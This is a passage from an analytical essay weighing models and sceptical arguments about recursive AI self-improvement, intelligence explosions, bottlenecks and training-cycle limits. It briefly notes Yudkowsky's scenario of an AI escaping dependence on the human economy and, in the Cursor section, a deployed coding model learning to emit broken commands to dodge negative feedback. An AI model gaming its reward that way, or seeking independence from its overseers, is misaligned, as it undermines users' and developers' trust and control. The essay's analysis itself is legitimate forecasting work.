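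The workforce estimate also does not fit well with the growth equation. Suppose 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people. With *λ* = 1.40, progress would become about 400,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take half a minute instead of 4.5 months. This result shows that *λ* cannot stay constant across a jump of this size. Chan and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they warn that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

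Trammell tries to repair this part of the model. In the standard equation, technology can advance at any speed if enough researchers work on it at once. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. There is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any moment. Better tools for dividing up the work and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, raise that limit. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

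If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. So in Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 is still necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

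AI researchers have some advantages here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Until somebody does this, the workforce estimate is better evidence of how many AI researchers could run than of how much faster they would make progress.

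### More researchers or better ones

In the basic model, AI researchers become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but never more intelligent, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the process a "labour explosion". In one way the model understates the case, since the same workforce could also try to make AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

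Chan and colleagues consider a second version, in which *A* measures how efficiently AI systems can be trained. Better training methods let the same chips produce a more capable AI, rather than more copies of the old one. They get the same equation only by assuming that the gain in ability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They admit that this assumption is questionable, and it matters because existing estimates of *r* are based on training efficiency.

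Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the number of researchers and their ability cannot replace each other so freely. If they could, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI research into many tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

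If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks left to people limit total research output. In Tadepalli's model, with his assumption about how poorly one task substitutes for another, an unchanged human staff with unlimited AI help could produce at most about six times as much research if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as much if it could do 90% of them. If only AI's capability improves, this limit rises, but the laboratory has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

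Tadepalli's model therefore has two versions of *r*, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must be above 1 for an explosion to occur. This happens in 49% of simulations based on recent trends, and efficiency is usually the weaker of the two. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could still hold progress back.

In Tadepalli's model, however, progress can keep accelerating even if people always do some of the research, as long as their share shrinks quickly enough. This allows a weaker version of the first of the old argument's five premises, which was that machines can do every step of the development cycle.

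### When AI pays for its own chips

Assuming a fixed amount of hardware simplifies the software argument but leaves out revenue. An AI that does useful work earns money that its owners can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could relieve shortages of compute and data. Chips would then no longer be an outside input, because revenue from the feedback loop would help pay for them.

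*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of the whole economy around this idea, with two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when research in one sector helps research in another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two together are stronger than the diminishing returns. The software loop could therefore contribute to an explosion even if it is too weak to accelerate by itself.

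In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary goods production, because returns have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors leads to singular growth within six years.

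Both the 13% and the six years depend on the generous assumption that more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Under that assumption, if AI does 13% of the tasks, each doubling of its work raises output by about 9%, no matter how many doublings came before. A hospital, for example, could keep treating more patients by adding more AI diagnosis, without ever adding nurses. With real bottlenecks, each doubling would add less than the one before, and the extra growth would fade.

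The four authors agree that such bottlenecks matter. They show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but they did not include this race between automation and bottlenecks in the six-year simulation. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

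## The view that self-improvement slows down or levels off

The best-known sceptics mostly accept that AI can help improve AI. They reject different premises of the old argument, so answering one sceptic may not answer the others.

### Many small innovations

Hanson doubts that one AI project could start small and, within days or weeks, outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 blog posts arguing about this. "Foom" is their word for such a sudden rise.

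Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood the technology years before almost anyone else, and it was trying to create a self-improvement loop. Yet its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

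If AI progress is like this, a single project will find only a small share of the improvements it needs and must get the rest from outside. Any improvement it sells or leaks also helps its rivals. To build a growing lead, the project would have to innovate faster than everybody else combined.

Hanson is bolder about growth than many of the people he argues with, and his disagreement with them is about who benefits from it. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts three events that suddenly and lastingly raised the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He grants that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be new, but dozens of new factors came and went over the same few million years, and growth jumped only three times. The gains also spread more equally with each jump, which he links to better ways of sharing innovations. He expects another jump when AI dominates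 the economy, and perhaps a further one a year or two later, according to a passage of his in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's feedback loop was too loose. He thinks the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and Engelbart's software never fed back into the minds of the people who wrote it. He also thinks people are bad at combining their thinking. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. Hanson expects a large AI to have the coordination problems of a large firm. One response, in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, is that training can adjust every part of a neural network towards a single objective, which no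 firm can do to its staff. This holds within one network, but thousands of separate agents working on separate experiments are more like a firm.

Hanson estimated that the scenario required an AI's abilities to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take years to reach the critical point, and that growth of two to six orders of magnitude would then be enough for the AI to develop nanotechnology. He added that his argument would hold just as well if the explosion lasted two years. But two years would give rivals far more time than a week to copy what worked.

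Yudkowsky and Hanson made less progress on diminishing returns. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell you how to make a car. He is right, because the flaws are evidence that there is room for improvement, but not of how hard the improvements are to find.

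In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the chance of the full scenario, in which the AI's goals also change without its owners noticing, at "much less than one percent". He argued that the advance would have to be very large, useful for almost everything and secret for a long time, and that each of these is rare. A commenter objected that the conditions are correlated. For example, if each had a probability of one in ten and they were independent, the probability of all three would be one in a thousand. If the other two usually held whenever the first did, it would be closer to one in ten.

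Later results have weakened part of Hanson's case. *Foom Update* said in 2022 that the impressive new AI systems had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement, which is out of date now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Hanson had also advised relying on concepts from economics "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth", so by his own rule the records of AI companies should now count for more. He acknowledged that fairly simple designs, trained on very large amounts of data, could do an impressively wide range of tasks. This makes it less likely that every ability needs its own innovations, although the data is the accumulated work of millions of people.

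Hanson also observed in 2022 that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. In 2026 Lambert described two or perhaps three labs consolidating their lead, which is more concentrated than Hanson's economy but less concentrated than Yudkowsky's single machine. Hanson's argument against a lone runaway project is still good, but it gives much less reason to think that the industry as a whole would slow down.

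### Intelligence as one part of a larger system

"The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes a broader objection, which Yudkowsky quotes and answers almost point by point. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a set of problems. He says that a human brain in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, that a clever person who grows up in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

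In Chollet's view, most human intelligence is in books, computers and institutions, and this larger system has been improving itself for centuries. He thinks progress has been roughly linear despite growing effort. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but adds that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

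The weakest part of the essay is its use of the "no free lunch" theorem. This theorem holds that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems, and Chollet concludes that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replies with three ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. The first always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. The second, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the record. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next head a probability of

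(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the probability of heads at about two-thirds. It works for a coin with any bias, but unlike a person, it would never detect that heads and tails were strictly alternating. None of the three methods would be useful in a universe where every sequence was equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns and some methods find more of them than others, so the theorem is not a valid objection.

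MIRI's reply about exceptional people is also convincing. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, so we can infer little from his limits about a machine with either advantage. Yudkowsky similarly notes that people reached the Moon even though the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it was far better than any person, which shows that a machine does not always need human culture to surpass human skill. But the program could easily play any number of games on a computer and get a definite result from each, while an experiment in AI research uses scarce chips, may take months and can be hard to interpret.

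Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames bureaucracies and does not expect a single unified AI to have that problem, but he offers no evidence for this, and the organisations now building AI are also made up of people. His reply to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially is stronger, because the world economy has done so. However, the economy grew with the help of more workers and more capital, so its growth does not show what a feedback loop would do if outside inputs stopped growing. The record of physics doesn't show this either, because nobody has a scale on which to compare relativity with the discoveries of a later half-century.

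Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much human thinking limits AI research. Chollet writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers, progress would be about fifty times as fast. If the computers were a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he would expect at most a fivefold gain. These are only guesses, but Chollet has to believe that speeding up the researchers would make hardly any difference, which is difficult to accept.

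Some of Chollet's examples are also out of date. In 2017 he called AI systems "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", which does not describe a language model that can write software, translate and answer medical questions. In a passage quoted by Willison, Chollet said that failing ARC-AGI-1, his set of abstract puzzles, means an almost total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. AI systems have since passed it. He also wrote that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920, but that was before AI systems began to prove important new theorems. His point about bottlenecks has held up better, partly because it does not depend on machines being narrow.

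### Growth claims that lack support

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants most of what Chollet denies. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that growth will then accelerate until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

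A growth trend alone does not show that the growth will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion must therefore explain why the growth would last, and Thorstad gives several reasons why it might not.

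One reason to expect self-improvement to slow down or level off is that the easiest ideas are found first. Better researchers find more ideas, but the remaining ones are still harder to find. Thorstad cites the falling number of new drugs per research dollar as a typical case. Another reason is the physical limits and cost of making chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

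He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If a share *f* of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can become at most 1/*f* times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. If one-tenth of the work stays at its old speed, for example, the limit is a tenfold speedup. By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky's guess that making researchers a thousand times faster would bring a fiftyfold gain implies that only about 2% of AI research would stay at its old speed.

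Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. If it grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. These results have the same weakness as the chess ratings discussed earlier, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure performance.

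Thorstad then argues that the philosophers' positive evidence is too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with skill at designing computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing them. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, models the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty, and gives reasons to expect a lot of effort and little difficulty. One is that an AI trained on a small database could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that this would help, but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long.

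The strongest reply starts from a footnote in which Thorstad explains that diminishing research productivity means a *fixed* amount of research produces less. In an automated loop, the amount of research grows, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The fishing argument therefore can't establish whether progress will slow without comparing this extra labour with the rising difficulty, as *r* does. Thorstad also notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

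A second reply is that the claim Thorstad attacks is an ambitious one. His case is strong against growth that heads for infinity, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also finds harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But Chan and colleagues get a tenfold acceleration from only nine doublings of software quality, or less than three orders of magnitude. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Physical limits don't rule out a big jump either, just as, in Yudkowsky's comparison, a supernova's finite temperature doesn't stop it from being lethal.

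These replies leave open the possibility of a short, intense burst of growth, but they don't provide the evidence Thorstad asked for, that growth would continue until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice. Recent AI progress is weaker evidence against Thorstad's view than against Chollet's, because Thorstad had already granted that machines might come close to human intelligence.

### Friction that builds up

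Lambert, a sceptic who trains language models, accepts in Interconnects that models are already improving themselves. He expects them to automate engineering and then basic research, including some choices about model design. But he calls the process "lossy", because adding computing power and agents also adds waste and repetition.

Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are already good at lowering a model's test loss, a single number that measures its prediction errors. But a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging something else. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after the main training run, is in the last 1–3% of performance. During his doctorate, people were very excited about software that would automatically find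 better model designs, but it never changed his job.

Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to reach a similar limit, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Company politics would add more delay. Most of the automated experiments he describes cost less than a million dollars a day, and he doubts that executives would give AI sole control of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

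To support his claim that friction increases over time, Lambert cites Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. He also quotes a summary of a patent study, which found that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. The patent rate is a poor measure of discovery because it counts major inventions and minor improvements equally. Lambert's own examples from training models are more persuasive.

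But friction alone does not stop a loop. Suppose that without friction, each round would bring 1.5 times the previous round's gain. If friction always removes 10% of this, the multiplier is 1.35, and the gains keep growing. If it removes 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40% in successive rounds, the multipliers are 1.35, 1.2, 1.05 and 0.9, so the gains grow for three rounds and then shrink. Lambert's argument therefore requires friction to rise or to be large from the beginning, and he has not measured either.

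The best reply to him is that many of the frictions he describes come from people, who run out of tasks to assign, have to supervise the agents, and compete for computing power. If AI takes over more of the management, these limits may disappear, as the limits of writing code by hand did. This reply works well against the example of the 300 tasks but is less effective against the similarity of the agents, since adding copies doesn't make them less alike. Somebody would also still have to decide to give the machines the money.

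An older argument challenges any forecast of steady progress. In a 2008 passage that appears in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving system should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it in between. But Lambert's forecast does not depend on such a precise balance, because AI companies keep adding chips and staff. A loop that would fade on its own can still look steady while these outside inputs grow.

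One of his doubts was that the stage after automated engineering and basic research might require more novel discoveries from the models. AI has since made such discoveries in mathematics, which weakens that doubt. But a new approach to AI can be harder to check than a proof, because evaluating it may take a large training run. He also concedes that AI could soon replace many remote workers, which would be a huge change even if progress after that was linear.

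### Slow institutions and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and think that people and organisations will determine how soon this changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are, both of which were transformative.

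Their main example is medicine. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues go further than many sceptics by asking whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. They see a bottleneck as a reason to start reforming an institution, not as proof that the technology will make little difference.

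This argument is about the effects of AI and has little bearing on the feedback loop. An AI company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Progress inside the laboratories could therefore speed up for some time while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that an AI able to design proteins could build its own biological and molecular machinery, and would then no longer depend on most of the human economy. His argument assumes a machine already far more capable than people, so it does not help to show that the loop would produce one.

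They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use easily verified tasks, on which AI has advanced rapidly. In their own first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

One reply is that a laboratory needs faster training programs, better data and models that score higher on tests, rather than publishable papers. Much of this work is easy to check, and gains there could speed up the rest. This refutes the idea that AI must master open-ended research before it can accelerate anything, but it doesn't show that AI can choose a promising new direction, which the old argument requires for an unbroken loop. The failed papers are good evidence about the agents of 2026, but little evidence of how long the gap will last. The three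 researchers plan to repeat the trials regularly with improved models, which is the right way to find out.

### Where the sceptics part from the argument

In the table, "open" means that a position leaves the premise undecided or hardly discusses it.

| Position | 1. Machines can do every step | 2. Gains outpace rising difficulty | 3. Compute and data last | 4. The loop quickens or its gains grow | 5. General intelligence grows, with no low ceiling |
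|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Accepts, eventually | Doubts, especially for one project | Open | Accepts as plausible for the whole economy | Accepts |
| Chollet | Denies | Denies | Open | Denies | Denies |
| Thorstad | Grants for the sake of argument | Denies over many rounds | Doubts | Denies over many rounds | Grants general intelligence, doubts how far it can grow |
| Lambert | Doubts | Denies | Doubts | Denies | Doubts |
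| Kapoor and colleagues | Doubts for current systems | Open | Open | Open | Doubts for open-ended tasks |

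## Whether running without pause makes the loop unbroken

Continuous computing ought to matter most to the fourth premise, that the loop gets quicker or brings larger gains. In his February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball predicts that the workforces of the leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He expects nearly all of the new staff to be machines that "neither sleep nor eat nor use the bathroom" and that become more capable every month, because making themselves smarter will be their only objective.

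Machines that run without pause will do more work in a month. Whether they also become more capable in that time depends on how their work is used to improve them, and how long that takes.

### What the extra hours are worth

Moving from a 40-hour week to a 168-hour one multiplies output by at most 4.2, once, and only for work that used to wait for office hours. A lab gains nothing on a training run, because the chips already run day and night, and little on experiments that researchers leave running when they go home.

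Even the factor of 4.2 assumes that an agent can work alone for a long time. Suppose the staff work from nine to five on weekdays, and the agent can continue for eight hours after they leave before it needs someone to check its results or correct a mistake. It then works 80 hours a week, only twice as many as the staff. If it can continue for sixteen hours, it works 120. To work all 168 hours of the week, it has to work alone for the 64 hours from five o'clock on Friday until nine o'clock on Monday.

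In February, Ball wrote that models were still unreliable at carrying out experiments over several days. By September, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. A machine may finish those tasks much sooner, so the human times don't directly measure how long it can work unsupervised.

Agents also have to wait for reasons unrelated to their abilities. If chips remain scarce, Ball expects labs to keep allocating them through bureaucracy and internal politics, which he thinks would be much harder to automate than coding.

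He doesn't assume that progress rises in proportion to the work done, either. Ten times as many researchers might only double the rate at which a lab finds efficiency gains, or raise it by as little as 20%, if the human researchers had already found most of the practical gains.

### The slowest step

Thorstad's limit on a process with one bottleneck is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to scientific research. If a share *q* of the work becomes *S* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

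1 / (1 − *q* + *q*/*S*)

times as fast. If 40% of the work becomes 90 times as fast, for example, the whole speeds up by only about 65%.

An AI lab might spend three months on research and then three months training a new model. If office hours limited all of the research, machines running around the clock would cut it to about three weeks. The full cycle would fall from six months to about 3.7, making it 1.6 times as fast. Faster research can at most halve the cycle, because training would still take three months. If machines did the research a thousand times as fast, they would finish it in about two hours, but the full cycle would take about three months.

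The training run limits how short the cycle can be, but not how much each cycle achieves. Instead of stopping after two hours, the machines could keep working for the full three months and put far more improvements into the next model. They could also continue during the training run, which uses a lot of chips but few researchers. If a lab already overlaps research and training completely, its cycle takes three months and faster research doesn't shorten it, so the entire benefit has to come from larger gains per cycle. Those gains depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which working at night does not change.

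### What a model learns while it runs

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. An agent could therefore work for a hundred nights and start the next one with the same weights. Its work improves the system only if the results go into something that lasts, such as notes that later copies can read, the scaffold's code, or the data and methods for a new training run.

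Companies have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. Transformer points out that malicious users could easily make a constantly updating model racist, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a company can delete a harmful document that its model looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But with fixed weights, a coding model can repeat the same mistake after a hundred corrections.

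Continual learning methods let a model update its weights from what it encounters in use. In early 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that computer scientists had worked on them for years without making them robust enough for large language models.

Notes are the most practical substitute. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent approaches that limit, it writes a summary for the next instance to continue from. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats memory files as compressed information that one instance leaves for another, and predicts that they will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at writing and using them. Such notes can save an agent from repeating a failed experiment. But the agent that reads them has the same weights as the one that wrote them, so it may miss the same things.

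Another substitute is to retrain the model very often. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described how it trains its Composer model on real users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, users kept the model's edits about 2% more often and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned some unwanted behaviors, such as producing broken commands because these spared it a negative score.

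Five hours between updates is remarkably short, but it doesn't make the loop unbroken. The company still needs a steady supply of users, because the training signal comes from their accepting or rejecting the model's work. A slightly better coding model also won't necessarily find a better way to train coding models. Composer's updates are good evidence that a lab can change a working model's weights many times a week, but much weaker evidence that such changes can build on one another for long.

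### Why infinite growth needs vanishing delays

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes these delays the centre of his mathematics. Most models of the loop are continuous, which means that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In such a model, ability *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*), and the time it takes to climb from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity is

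∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity.

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1, so ability reaches infinity after one year if time is measured in years.

Some super-exponential growth fails this test. For *f*(*A*) = *A* ln *A*, the integral is infinite. Starting from 2, ability is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if *A* counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In continuous models, however, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range between exponential and singular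 growth.

The range becomes much wider when improvements arrive in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone near its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so at a distance of 30 metres the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. People can usually ignore steps that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

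Let *A*<sub>*n*</sub> be the ability after *n* trips round the loop. Then

*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>).

With *f*(*A*) = *A*² again and one trip around the loop each year, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when this one has only doubled. A faster-growing *f* would make the numbers larger but never infinite, because only a finite number of trips happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

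Singular growth is therefore possible only if the trips get shorter. If *T*<sub>*n*</sub> is the generation time of the *n*th trip, Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the trips add up to infinity, so that ability grows without bound.

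If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips around the loop fit in before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability never passes a fixed limit, however many trips there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, and ability passes every level within that time.

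Ord compares two loops to show that doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. In the first, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies ability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. In the second, it takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> of a year, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/*n* to ability. If both start at 1, each completes its fourth trip after a little more than two years. By then, ability is a 620-digit number in the first loop and about 3 in the second. But only the second loop is singular, because its generation times add up to about 100 years, while those of the first have no finite total.

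The singular loop would therefore look harmless for decades, while the non-singular one would surpass people almost immediately. Whether growth is singular is a clear mathematical question, but the answer is a poor guide to how soon anyone should worry.

The theorem also shows why a falling doubling time can mislead. Doubling time depends on both how long each trip around the loop takes and how much it achieves, so it can shrink towards zero even if every trip takes three months. In Chan and colleagues' example of a tenfold speed-up, the ninth doubling takes about half a month. If every improvement required a three-month training run, each run at that stage would have to deliver six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement. That is conceivable, but much more demanding than a smooth curve suggests.

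### The four-year sum with a floor

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, even a small one, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time.

If no doubling can take less than three months, computing speed in Solomonoff's series of two years, one year, six months and so on never becomes infinite. The first four doublings take 3¾ years, as before. The fifth takes three months instead of about six weeks, and every later doubling also takes three months. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computing speed is 32 times its starting level, rising to 512 times after five years and 8,192 times after six. Growth is now exponential, with four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, every year.

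That is still far faster than during the first doubling, when speed grew about 1.4-fold a year. With a minimum of six months per trip, speed would eventually grow fourfold a year, and with a minimum of one month it would grow 4,096-fold. These figures assume that each trip doubles speed. If later trips brought larger gains, growth could remain super-exponential despite the minimum, but speed still couldn't become infinite in a finite time.

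Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could shrink no further, progress would settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off as it approached some ceiling.

During the accelerating phase, it would be very hard to tell how the process will end. If ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. This pattern never reaches infinity, but someone using the standard economic equation would conclude that it was heading there. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that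 governments could require the leading labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### How short a training run can get

Emberson and Edelman (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, looked at 38 models that were among the five largest of their time and found that training time had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. They expected this growth to end around 2027, give or take a couple of years, when the longest runs would reach about nine months. Rather than train for longer than that, a lab would do better to start later with newer algorithms and chips.

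A simple calculation gives the same limit. Suppose that better algorithms and chips raise the value of a month's training at a continuous rate of *g* a year. To finish on a given date, a run of *L* years has to start *L* years earlier, with the methods of that time. Its value is then proportional to

*L* × *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>,

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the money. This makes *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and the best length about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches its median estimate.

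The same formula suggests that if AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast and chips improved as before, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best length for a training run would fall to about 32 days. Runs would be shorter because an automated lab would lose too much by committing to old methods for three months. But the formula doesn't show whether a lab could train a much better model in a month.

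Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, considers how much retraining would slow the software loop. He estimates that AI software has to double about five times before the research gets twice as fast. For the whole cycle to get twice as fast, the lab also has to halve the training time. One more doubling of training efficiency makes this possible, if the lab uses it to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Progress then takes six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

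Retraining matters more in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the speed of research, the extra doubling required by retraining would raise the total to two, and progress would accelerate only half as readily.

The 20% figure is also based on the assumption that training runs have been getting shorter as AI gradually took over the research. In Davidson's simulations, the delay is longer if the takeover is sudden. In one of them, software reaches infinity in five months if there is no retraining, in ten months if the first training run takes 30 days, and in 16 months if it takes 100 days. He concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or labs can achieve a lot without retraining.

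These simulations can still reach infinity because none of them sets a minimum retraining time. They are useful for estimating the delay while training can keep getting shorter, but growth would stay finite if there were a minimum. Forethought adds that retraining could slow the loop much more if a lab can't spread a training run over enough chips.

### Improving a model without starting again

A lab can improve a model through post-training and scaffold changes, without a new main training run. Chan and colleagues add that more efficient methods could reach a given level of ability with less training. Forethought mentions better prompts, better tool use and cheaper ways to run a model, all of which take effect immediately.

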